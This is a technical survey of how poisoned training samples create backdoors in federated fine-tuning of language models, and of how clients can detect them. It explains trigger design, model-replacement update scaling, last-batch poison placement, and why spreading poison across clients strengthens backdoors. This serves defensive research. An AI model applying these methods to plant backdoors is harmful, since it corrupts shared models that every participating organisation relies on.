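# Finding poisoned samples in federated LLM fine-tuning when clients' data and poisoning ratios differ

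## Federated fine-tuning, poisoned data and how clients differ

In federated fine-tuning, several organisations adapt one large language model together while each keeps its training data on its own machines. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Hospitals, banks and law firms hold text that would make a model more useful to them, but regulation or confidentiality often stops them from pooling it. The participating organisations, called clients, exchange changes to the model's parameters instead of the text, and a central server coordinates them.

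This privacy means that nobody can inspect all the data. If someone tampers with a few hundred examples at one client, the effect can pass into the shared model and from there to every other client. Finding those examples is harder than in ordinary training because each client sees only its own data, and clients' data differ in subject matter and in how much has been tampered with.

### One round of training

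McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. They had mobile phones in mind, but organisations training a language model follow the same steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the clients, or to a random selection of them.
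2. Each client trains on its own data, starting from those parameters.
3. Each client sends back the result. The change it made is its update.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

If client *k* has $n_k$ training samples, all clients together have $n$, and $w_{t+1}^k$ stands for the parameters that client *k* reaches in round *t*, the server computes

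$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

If two clients have 5,000 samples in total and one of them has 4,000, that client therefore has a weight of 0.8. Clients can send either their new parameters or only the changes, and the average will be the same because they all started from the same parameters. Sharing a starting point can also affect how good the average is. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters and got a bad model. When the two had started from the same parameters, the average was better than either model.

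Language models have billions of parameters, far too many to send back and forth every round. Most federations therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W_0$ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

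The rank $r$ is small, often 4 or 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 4, training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Matrix A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Hu and colleagues used this method to cut the saved file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In federated fine-tuning, the clients and server exchange only the A and B matrices.

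There is a catch in the averaging. Servers commonly average the A matrices and the B matrices separately, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products:

$$\Big(\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n} B_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n} A_k\Big) \neq \sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n} B_k A_k .$$

Averaging A and B separately causes an error even when each matrix is a single number. If one client has B = 1 and A = 3, and another has B = 3 and A = 1, each client's update changes the weight by 3. The server averages each matrix to 2, so it changes the weight by 4. *PreLort* (2026) traces the discrepancy to cross terms, in which one client's B multiplies another client's A. *CFLoRA* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error grows with the number of local training steps and with the differences between the clients' data. To address this, *CFLoRA* trains either a column of B or the matching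 row of A in any one round, but not both.

Doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, so two clients can send quite different matrices with the same product. A defender who compares clients should account for this.

### Backdoors and triggers

A poisoned sample is a training example that someone has altered to teach the model unwanted behaviour. Here this is usually a backdoor, which means the model works normally until its input contains a particular feature, the trigger, and then produces an output the attacker chose.

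Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example of a backdoor in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*. They inserted a trigger, the invented word "BadMagic", at a random place in some of the training instructions and replaced the answers with one fixed refusal. When asked about the advantages of digital technology in the classroom, a clean model lists some, but the backdoored model apologises and declines to answer if the trigger appears in the middle of the question. Because well-behaved models also refuse some requests, a model with this backdoor can be mistaken for a cautious one.

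Ordinary training data pairs many different questions with many different answers, but in the usual backdoor every question with the trigger leads to the same answer. Several detection methods rely on this regularity. The trigger may be much less regular, though. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used as triggers rare tokens such as "cf" and "tq", a complete sentence about watching a 3D movie, and a biblical writing style, which leaves no odd string to search for. Even a common word like "Firstly" can be a trigger.

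A poisoned sample can have a correct answer. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) distinguished dirty-label poison, where the attacker may falsify the answer, from clean-label poison, where the answer is correct. For the clean-label version, they looked for positive texts that mention the trigger phrase (in their experiments, James Bond) many times but that a model would classify as negative. An annotator who checks the labels finds nothing to correct, yet the model learns to associate the phrase with positive sentiment. In their main experiment, which used dirty-label poison, they altered five sentiment and toxicity datasets and tested the model on thirteen other tasks. The backdoor carried over to the new tasks, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. So a client cannot assume that poison in the data for one task will affect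 only that task, or that a normal test score means its data is clean.

### Malicious clients and affected clients

Poison can reach the shared model in two ways, and they call for different defences.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) studied deliberate attacks. They assumed an attacker who fully controls the data, training procedure and submitted parameters of one or a few participants. The attacker can change tactics from round to round but does not control the server's averaging or anyone else's training. This is enough for an attack they call model replacement, in which the attacker scales up its change so that the average lands close to its own model. In a federation of ten equal clients, for example, the server divides each client's change by ten, so the attacker multiplies its own by ten before sending it. Attacks through the data alone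 are much weaker. In one of their word-prediction tasks, such an attack needed 400 participants to match what model replacement could do with 8.

An affected client is honest. It follows the protocol to the letter, but its data contain poisoned samples that it does not know about. The term comes from Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, who list the likely sources:

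- users, whose conversations a service provider later uses for training
- crowd workers, who write or label examples for pay
- third parties, who publish datasets that others download without checking.

The attacker in this case is upstream of the clients. They can put anything in the data they contribute but cannot change the training code. A single poisoned dataset may end up at many clients at once.

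For a defender, affected and malicious clients differ mainly in whether they cooperate. An affected client wants to find the poison, so the server can ask it to search its own data and report a summary of what it found, whereas a malicious client would lie. A server may reasonably discard the whole update from a client it suspects is malicious, but if an affected client's data are 6% poisoned, discarding its update also loses the contribution of the 94% that are clean.

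The server cannot always tell malicious clients from affected ones by their updates. A malicious client that only poisons its data and then trains as instructed can send the same update as an affected client with the same data. Both threats can also be present in one federation, so Zhao, Hu and colleagues designed *ProtegoFed*, which searches for poisoned samples among honest clients, to run alongside defences against malicious ones.

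### Three numbers that describe the poison

Suppose client *k* holds $n_k$ samples, of which $m_k$ are poisoned. Its local poisoning ratio is

$$p_k = \frac{m_k}{n_k}.$$

The share of clients affected is the number of clients with at least one poisoned sample, divided by the number of clients. The overall poisoned share counts samples over the whole federation:

$$p = \frac{\sum_k m_k}{\sum_k n_k} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, p_k .$$

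The overall poisoning ratio is the average of the clients' ratios weighted by their sample counts, as in FedAvg. An unweighted average can be badly misleading. If one client has 9,000 samples with 2% poisoned and another has 1,000 with 20% poisoned, the unweighted average is 11%, but the overall ratio is 3.8%.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat* uses ρ for the share of clients affected, while the paper by Biswas and colleagues uses it for the attacker's local poisoning ratio. Similarly, "10% poisoned" could mean 10% of clients or 10% of an attacker's local data.

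Now take ten clients with 1,000 samples each, and put 600 poisoned samples among them.

| | Spread evenly | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | 60 at each client | 600 at one client, none at the other nine |
| Local poisoning ratio | 6% everywhere | 60% at one client, 0% at nine |
| Share of clients affected | 100% | 10% |
| Overall poisoned share | 6% | 6% |

The last row is the same for both federations, but they differ in most other ways. When the poisoned samples are spread evenly, every client's update carries a weak trace of the backdoor. No client stands out, so the server can't detect the poisoning by looking for unusual clients, and each client must find its own 60 poisoned samples among 1,000. However, clean samples are a large majority within each client.

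In the concentrated case, the affected client has the opposite problem, because most of its data are poisoned. If it groups its samples and assumes the largest group is clean, it will keep the 600 poisoned samples and may discard the 400 clean ones. It may be unable to detect this mistake from its own data alone. Comparing its groups with the clean data on the other nine clients could reveal the mistake, but only if clean data look roughly alike across clients, which they often don't.

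How strong a backdoor each arrangement produces is a separate matter, which depends on both the local ratio and the number of clients affected.

### What "non-IID" can mean

In federated learning, client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client's samples could have been drawn at random from one common pool, and non-IID otherwise. McMahan and colleagues introduced the non-IID setting for phones, where one person's typing doesn't represent everyone's.

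Work on poisoned federations uses "non-IID" for at least two kinds of difference between clients. One is content heterogeneity, where clients' clean data differ in topic, task, language or style. The other is uneven poisoning, where the local poisoning ratio differs. Biswas and colleagues use the term in the first sense, meaning that one client has mostly, say, summarisation tasks and another mostly open questions. *ProtegoFed* uses it in the second sense, with poisoning ratios that vary from client to client, for instance anywhere between 0 and 40%. A method that passes the test in one paper may therefore still fail the test in the other.

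Clients can differ in content, in poisoning ratio, or in both. If ten insurers hold similar customer letters and one of them has bought a contaminated dataset, their poisoning ratios differ but their content hardly does. A clinic, a court and a software firm that each have 6% poisoned data differ only in content. Detection is harder when clients differ in both, because a cluster of samples unlike any other client's data may be poisoned, or it may be the only cardiology data in the federation.

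Content heterogeneity does harm even without an attacker. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, trained an image classifier with FedAvg on increasingly dissimilar clients. In the most skewed settings accuracy was 30.1%, against 86.0% for a model trained on the same images in one place. (A change to the server's averaging step recovered much of the loss, to 76.9%.)

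Clients' data can differ in more than one way. *Adaptive Federated Distillation for Multi-Domain Non-IID Textual Data* (2025) separates differences in labels from differences in language. In its experiment on language, five clients held reviews of five types of Amazon product, such as car parts and baby goods. Such clients could have the same proportions of positive and negative reviews but share little vocabulary.

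### The Dirichlet split

Real federations rarely publish their data, so researchers divide a public dataset among simulated clients. Most use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to 1, to control how much the clients differ. Hsu and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They drew ten class proportions for each of 100 clients, then gave each client 500 images in those proportions.

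The concentration parameter α controls how much the mix of categories varies between clients. (It is unrelated to LoRA's scaling constant, which is also called α.) As α approaches zero, each client ends up with a single category, while at very large α all clients approach the same mix. The table below shows illustrative draws for two clients from a dataset with four equally common categories. The last column gives the standard deviation of any one category's share, calculated as $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{K}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{K}\right)/(K\alpha+1)}$ with K = 4.

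| α | First client | Second client | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93%, 7%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 99% | 37 points |
| 1 | 48%, 29%, 17%, 6% | 8%, 35%, 12%, 45% | 19 points |
| 100 | 26%, 23%, 27%, 24% | 25%, 27%, 23%, 25% | 2 points |

Two papers that report the same α may have used different splits. The table follows the convention in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), where α applies directly to every category. Hsu and colleagues first multiply α by the overall class proportions, so with ten equal classes their α = 5 gives the same skew as α = 0.5 in the other convention. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) draws each label's split across clients instead of each client's mix of labels. Clients then get different amounts of data as well as different mixes, so FedAvg gives them different weights.

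Researchers can also draw poisoning ratios from a Dirichlet distribution, as Zhao, Hu and colleagues did for some of their *ProtegoFed* tests. An α in a paper on poisoned clients may therefore describe the spread of poisoning ratios rather than differences in content.

### Why text is harder to split than labelled images

Each CIFAR-10 image has a label, such as "frog" or "truck", which researchers can use to split the data among clients. Instruction data, the usual material for fine-tuning a chat model, consist of requests and free-text responses without such labels. Researchers therefore need a substitute to split by, and some substitutes are much better than others.

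Dolly-15k, a public instruction dataset, records a task category for each example, and *MoE Router-Guided Clustering for Heterogeneous Federated Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses these categories to give each client a single task. For Alpaca, another instruction dataset, Biswas and colleagues had to create categories from the leading verb of each instruction. Grouping by verb separates "translate" from "summarise" but would put a summary of a contract with a summary of a recipe.

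Splitting multiple-choice questions by answer option is a poorer way to make clients differ. *Just Talk Once* (2026) and *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) both do this with five clients, the latter according to whether the correct answer is A, B, C or D. The split is nominally non-IID, but a client whose medical questions mostly have the answer C may well have questions on the same medical topics as the other clients. This split therefore barely tests whether unusual content confuses a search for poisoned samples.

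Text can also be divided among clients without using categories. *FedLNS* (2026) cuts a text collection, in its original order, into 400 contiguous pieces and gives each client two. Neighbouring passages tend to share a topic, a source or a style, so the clients differ in content, though nobody can say precisely by how much.

### Measuring the attack and the search

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs for which the finished model produces the attacker's output. The rate for a clean model depends on what counts as success. It should be near zero for a backdoor that adds a fixed sentence with a link, but a little higher for a refusal backdoor, because clean models sometimes refuse too. In one comparison by Biswas and colleagues, the refusal rate was 5% with no attacker present. Researchers also report accuracy on clean inputs, because a defence can lower the attack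 success rate by ruining the model.

Recall and precision measure the search for poisoned samples. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the search flags, and precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Suppose a search flags 1,000 of the 10,000 samples in the ten-client federation above, and 570 of the flagged samples are poisoned. Recall is 95%, since the search found 570 of the 600 poisoned samples. Precision is 57%, and F1 is 71%. Removing the flagged samples would discard 430 clean samples, under 5% of the clean data, and leave 30 poisoned samples in.

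F1 gives equal weight to missed poisoned samples and wrongly discarded clean ones, though defenders rarely consider these errors equally serious. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao and colleagues regard missed poison as the most serious error because it leaves the backdoor in place, while a modest loss of clean data does little harm. On that view, a search with 95% recall and 57% precision is better than one with 57% recall and 95% precision, although their F1 scores are identical.

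A single recall figure for a whole federation can also hide which clients missed their poisoned samples. If ten clients each have 60 poisoned samples, and nine find all of theirs while the tenth finds none, recall is still 90%. Recall is undefined for a client with no poisoned samples, and every sample that client flags is a false alarm.

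## How much poison, on how many clients, creates a backdoor

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat*, Zhao and colleagues found that honest clients can train a working backdoor into a shared model when only 2% of each client's data is poisoned. They also found that if just one client in ten has poisoned data, even a local poisoning ratio of 10% may have almost no effect. The overall poisoned share is therefore only a rough guide to the danger, which also depends on how the poison is spread across clients and how long they train.

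### Ten honest clients

Zhao and colleagues simulated ten clients fine-tuning Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA or SimpleQuestions, two sets of factual questions with short answers. The clients had IID data and trained LoRA matrices of rank 4 for 100 rounds, with one pass over their local data in each round. The researchers inserted either the word "Firstly" or rare tokens such as "cf" and "mn" into the questions as triggers.

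With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 92.8% and 99.5% in all eight combinations of model, dataset and trigger. The trigger "Firstly" averaged 96.9% and the rare tokens 96.0%, so an attacker gains nothing by using a strange trigger that someone might notice. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao and colleagues got similar results on a third set of questions, WebQA, where poisoning 10% of the data at each of ten IID clients gave success rates from 91.2% to 99.8%.

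They then lowered the poisoning ratio while keeping every client affected. At 2%, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time, and from 6% upwards the success rate levelled off near 95%. Accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly. A ratio of 2% is easy to miss by hand, because someone who reads 50 random samples from such a client has a 36% chance of seeing no poison.

Another series of experiments varied the number of affected clients and kept each one's poisoning ratio at 10%. The attack success rate was below 1% with one affected client out of ten and above 60% with four. The researchers also searched, in steps of one percentage point, for the lowest local ratio that gave 60% success. This ratio fell as more clients were affected.

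### Spread out or concentrated

These results are easier to compare as overall shares. The table assumes that the ten clients have equal amounts of data.

| Affected clients | Local poisoning ratio | Overall poisoned share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | over 70% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | about 95% |

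Four clients with 10% poison hold twice as many poisoned samples as ten clients with 2%, yet the backdoor seems no stronger, and possibly weaker. The comparison is imperfect because the two rows may differ in model, data or trigger. Zhao and colleagues describe the local-ratio series by its trigger and the affected-client series by its dataset.

Simple arithmetic would predict that spreading makes no difference. Suppose every client takes τ small gradient steps per round with learning rate η, and let $g$ be the average gradient of a poisoned sample. Client *k* then moves its parameters by about $-\eta\tau p_k g$ because of the poison, and FedAvg combines these movements into

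$$-\eta\tau g \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, p_k = -\eta\tau p\, g .$$

The estimate depends only on the overall share $p$ of poisoned samples, so poisoning 20% of the samples at one client of ten should have the same effect as poisoning 2% at all ten.

The estimate does not account for how gradients change as a model learns. If one client has a lot of poison, its model may learn the trigger halfway through local training, and the remaining poisoned samples then change the model little. If ten clients have a little poison each, none of their models learns the trigger that fully in a round, so every poisoned sample still contributes to the updates. This would explain an advantage for spread-out poison, though nobody has tested it directly.

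*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a defence that compares client updates, but it also reports attacks against plain FedAvg with no defence. The experiments used ten clients and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the backdoor made the model insult anyone whose question contained the trigger. Here the attackers were malicious clients, which also multiplied their updates by 1.2. The table gives the average success of five backdoors with different triggers, again assuming clients of equal size.

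| Malicious clients | Local poisoning ratio | Overall poisoned share | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 4 of 10 | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 2 of 10 | 50% | 10% | 16% |
| 3 of 10 | 50% | 15% | 38% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 16% | 53% |
| 4 of 10 | 50% | 20% | 68% |

Four clients with 20% poison did better than two clients with 50%, although the two had more poison in total. Four clients with 40% also clearly beat three with 50%, with nearly the same total. (For four clients at 20%, the paper's text gives an average of 38.33%, but its five individual results average 28.33%.)

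The individual results behind the averages are very noisy. For the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", the attack success rate was 36% with two malicious clients and only 4% with three. I would expect more poison to help the attack, so this drop probably reflects chance differences between training runs.

The two studies also differ on how much poison an attacker needs. Chen and colleagues' attackers had to poison about 20% of all the data to reach a 68% success rate, while in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat* 2% was enough to exceed 70%. One obvious difference is that Chen and colleagues trained for at most 20 rounds, compared with 100 in the other study, so their models saw each poisoned sample far fewer times. A poisoning ratio that looks harmless in a short trial run may therefore create a backdoor in a longer one.

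### Separating the number of clients from the amount of poison

Adding an affected client usually also adds poison, which makes it hard to tell which of the two strengthens the backdoor. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found this problem in *SoK*, their survey of distributed backdoor attacks, where each of several malicious clients trains on one piece of a trigger. Earlier researchers had compared four attackers who each used one piece with a single attacker who used the whole trigger, and had attributed the difference to splitting the trigger. Lian and colleagues added a comparison with four attackers who all used the whole trigger, and carried out 875 training runs on image classifiers.

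Going from one attacker to several raised the attack success rate in every setting tested, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger had a much smaller effect. But the extra attackers also added more poison, so this result alone doesn't separate the effect of more attackers from the effect of more poison.

One of their control experiments does, at least in part. In it, four attackers poisoned only a quarter as many samples each, which gave them about the same total as a single attacker. Lian and colleagues used this control for a different purpose, but subtracting their reported differences gives the following success rates at the end of the attack:

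| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker | 51.5% | 29.9% |
| Four attackers, same total poison | 80.6% | 70.8% |
| Four attackers, four times the poison | 87.0% | 94.4% |

On CIFAR-10, 29 of the 35.5 points gained by adding attackers remain when the total amount of poison is held constant. About 8% of the single attacker's samples were poisoned, against 2% for each of the four attackers, and these ratios are close to the local ratios in the language-model experiments. The amount of poison mattered more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

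However, the advantage of having more attackers comes largely from poison reaching the model more often. The server picked ten of 100 clients at random in each of 200 rounds, so a single attacker sent about 20 updates, while four attackers sent about 80 in total. In a separate test with enlarged updates, Lian and colleagues let one attacker inject its update four times. After 100 further rounds of clean training, its backdoor was within 6.1 points of the one left by four attackers who had injected once each.

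In a small federation of companies, every client may take part in every round, in which case spreading the poison wouldn't bring this gain in frequency. The attackers in these image experiments were also malicious clients, who trained for six local passes on CIFAR-10 while honest clients trained for two. The numbers therefore can't be assumed to apply to affected clients, but as in both language-model studies, spreading poison across many clients was worse than putting the same amount on one.

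### How the backdoor shows up in the updates

Zhao and colleagues explain the danger of spread-out poison as an accumulation of weak signals. Clients' updates contain a lot of random variation, which partly cancels when the server averages them. The poison pushes every affected client in the same direction, so its effect survives the averaging. They describe the update of an affected client as

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}} + \varepsilon_k ,$$

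where $\Delta_k^{\text{task}}$ is what the client learns from clean data, $\Delta_k^{\text{bd}}$ is what it learns from poison, λ is the weight of the poison and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise.

To measure the backdoor's part in the averaged update, they first need its direction. They take the mean update of the affected clients, subtract the mean update of the clean clients, and scale the result to length 1:

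$$\hat v = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} \rVert} .$$

They then split the server's averaged update $\Delta$ into a part along this direction, $(\Delta\cdot\hat v)\hat v$, and the remainder. The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio, or BSNR, compares their squared lengths:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert (\Delta\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v \rVert^2} .$$

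The "noise" in the name is mostly useful learning from the clean data.

A simplified case shows how the ratio depends on ρ, the share of clients affected. Suppose that all clients have the same task update $t$, that affected clients add a backdoor component of length $a$ at right angles to it, and that there is no random variation. The averaged update is then $t + \rho a \hat v$, and

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\rho^2 a^2}{\lVert t \rVert^2} .$$

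If the backdoor component is as long as the task update, the ratio is 0.01 with one client in ten affected, 0.16 with four and 0.25 with five. Zhao and colleagues instead predict proportional growth, and the peak values they measured rose roughly linearly up to ρ = 0.5. The simplified case may be wrong because it keeps $a$ fixed, whereas the model learns the backdoor sooner when more clients have poisoned data.

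Past the halfway point, the measured ratio falls. This does not mean that the backdoor gets weaker. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the measurement, because fewer and fewer clean clients are left to compare with. Some basic statistics supports them. If individual updates vary with variance σ² and there are $K$ clients, the difference between the two group means has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K\rho(1-\rho)} ,$$

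which is smallest at ρ = 0.5. For ten clients it is 0.4σ² when five are affected and 1.1σ² when one or nine are. When all ten are affected, there is no clean group and nobody can compute the ratio, even though this is the most dangerous arrangement in their experiments.

The ratio also changes during training. It rises quickly at first, when the model does not yet give the attacker's answer to triggered questions and the poisoned samples produce large gradients. It peaks while the model is learning the backdoor fastest, then declines because a model that already gives the attacker's answer has little left to learn from the poison. The peak comes earlier when more clients are affected.

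The best time for a server to compare clients' updates is early in training, because affected clients later send updates much like everyone else's, even though the backdoor stays in the model.

The BSNR can't be used to detect a backdoor, though, because computing it requires knowing which clients are affected, as researchers do when they planted the poison themselves. It would also be harder to interpret if the clients' data differed in content. If the affected clients were the hospitals, for example, the difference between the group means would partly reflect medical content as well as the backdoor.

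### Count or share

For pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, there is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

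The same pattern appeared in centralised fine-tuning, where attacks using a fixed number of poisoned samples worked about as well among 100,000 clean samples as among 1,000. Diluting a contaminated dataset with clean data may therefore give a company little protection.

Whether this carries over to a federation depends on where the clean data go. In centralised training, more clean data means more training steps, but the steps that contain poison are still there at full size. A federation works the same way if its existing clients collect more clean data and still pass over all of it in every round. If new clean clients join instead, they train in parallel, and the server's averaging shrinks the contribution of every poisoned sample. For $K$ clients of equal size that each make one pass with batches of $b$ samples, the combined push from $m$ poisoned samples is about

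$$-\frac{\eta}{b}\,\frac{m}{K}\, g .$$

Suppose one client in a federation of ten has 250 poisoned samples. The poisoned samples' push on the model in each round stays the same if all ten clients collect ten times as much clean data, but falls to a tenth if 90 clean clients of the original size join.

Many federations limit each client to a fixed number of steps per round, as Chen and colleagues did with a maximum of 15. Under such a limit, clean data dilutes the poison wherever it is added, because a client with more clean samples draws poisoned ones less often. The push toward the backdoor then depends on the overall share of poisoned samples, as in the earlier formula.

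These are estimates for small steps of plain gradient descent, and none of the federated experiments here held the number of poisoned samples constant while adding clean data. Also, a model typically sees a document about once in pretraining, but the clients in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat* went through their data 100 times, so 20 poisoned samples at one client appeared in training 2,000 times in total. A defender can't treat 250 poisoned samples as a safe limit for fine-tuning, or assume that an attacker will always succeed with that many.

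### Do differences in content strengthen the attack?

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, backdoor attacks were, if anything, less effective when clients' data were more heterogeneous, although they write that heterogeneity makes the attacks considerably more effective. The table shows success rates without a defence as the clients' data become more alike, from α = 0.1 to the IID split in the last row. One of the five backdoors behaved very differently from the rest, so it has its own column.

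| α | All five backdoors | Backdoor with three alternative triggers | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.85% | 6.32% | 68.2% |
| 0.5 | 61.82% | 29.29% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 67.72% | 57.58% | 70.3% |
| 100 | 72.92% | 56.12% | 77.1% |
| IID | 66.15% | 50.00% | 70.2% |

The paper's text gives 61.82% as the average for α = 0.1, but that is the average for α = 0.5. Both averages are lower than the IID result. Most of the decline at low α comes from the backdoor in the third column, where each poisoned sample contains one of three triggers at random, so each trigger appears in only about a third of the poisoned samples. The rates for the other four backdoors hardly changed. Each rate was measured on about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

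The experiment also provides little evidence about clients whose texts differ in content, because Chen and colleagues sorted the texts into five categories by length and used α to vary the mix. A client with α = 0.1 might have almost all long examples, but they would cover the same range of topics as everyone else's.

Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, examined the question more thoroughly, with small models for images and tweets. They limited how many classes each client could have and defined a heterogeneity index

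$$HI = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C-1} ,$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of classes per client and $C$ the number in the whole dataset. The index is 0 when clients may have every class and 1 when each has only one. Half of the clients in each round were malicious, and half of their data was poisoned, which is far more poison than in the language-model studies.

As the index rose, the median success rate fell and the results became much less predictable. Zawad and colleagues suggest that a client with few classes learns the features specific to those classes so strongly that they outweigh the trigger. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, found that their own attack on image classifiers instead succeeded more often as clients' data became less alike.

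The unpredictability may matter more than the median. Zawad and colleagues found no clear relationship between success and either the number of attackers or the total amount of poison, in apparent conflict with the studies above. What mattered most was which classes the malicious clients had. They measured the mismatch between the malicious data and the whole federation's data with a chi-squared distance:

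$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i} ,$$

where $E_i$ is the frequency of class *i* in the federation and $O_i$ its frequency in the malicious data. If the federation has equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, malicious data with a 60:40 mix have a distance of 0.04, and with a 90:10 mix the distance is 0.64.

Attacks worked best when this distance was small. In one test, the researchers misinformed attackers about the federation's data, so the attackers designed their poison for the wrong mix of classes. Success rates on the three datasets were between 84% and 100% when attackers had accurate information, and between 10% and 24% at a distance of 0.9.

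A malicious client can also choose when during local training to use its poison. Zawad and colleagues put it all in the last batch, so that no clean data could overwrite its effect before the client sent its update. The attack worked well with poison making up 0.2% of the total training data. An upstream attacker normally can't do this, because the affected client shuffles its samples.

That attacker may still do better if the poisoned data resembles the federation's data. A contaminated set of general questions and answers resembles what many clients have, and several of them may download it. Poison in a collection of cardiology reports would probably reach fewer clients and might transfer less well to other subjects. No experiment covered here tested this with language models and affected clients. The 2% result comes from clients with IID data, and the dangerous ratio could be higher or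 lower for clients as different as a clinic, a court and a software firm.

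## Searching for poisoned samples on a single client

A client can look for poisoned samples by computing the gradient of the loss on each training example. This per-sample gradient gives the direction and size of the change that the example would make to the model, and the client can compute it before training begins. In the usual backdoor, every poisoned sample has the same answer, so their gradients point in similar directions. A clustering algorithm can then separate them from the clean samples even if nobody knows the trigger. This works well on several thousand samples in one place, but much less reliably on the few hundred that a single client may have.

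### Why poisoned samples have similar gradients

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position *t*, its output layer multiplies an internal vector $h_t$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, give the gradient for this matrix:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^{\top} .$$

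Here $p_t$ contains the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens, and $e_{y_t}$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. Tokens that the model predicts with high probability contribute little. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.95, the error for that token is −0.05, but if it gave 0.01, the error is −0.99.

The three methods that search gradients for poisoned samples are GradSentry, ProtegoFed and GraCeFul, which was designed for pooled data. In the main tests of all three, a poisoned answer was the correct answer followed by an invitation to click on a link. Clean answers in the four question sets average about five tokens, and the added sentence has about a dozen. Most terms in a poisoned sample's gradient therefore come from the same tokens, whatever the question. These terms are also large, because a model that hasn't yet learned the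 backdoor assigns a low probability to a link after an answer such as the name of a country. The gradients of two clean samples about different subjects have much less in common.

*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation based on frequency, meaning how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes. If a backdoor makes a sentiment classifier answer "positive" whenever the trigger appears, the output stays the same however the rest of the sentence varies, so the backdoor is a low-frequency function. The clean task also needs high frequencies, because a small change, such as from "I liked it" to "I never liked it", can reverse the answer. Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies first, so they should learn the backdoor early.

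To check this, they trained BERT, a small language model, on poisoned movie-review sentences and split its outputs into slowly and quickly varying parts. For triggered sentences, nearly all of the output was in the slow part throughout training, and the fast part was typically about a hundredth as large as for clean sentences. After an unsteady start, the model also learned the backdoor much faster than the clean task. They measured all of this on a two-class classifier, which is very different from a model that writes free text.

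### What the cosine transform adds

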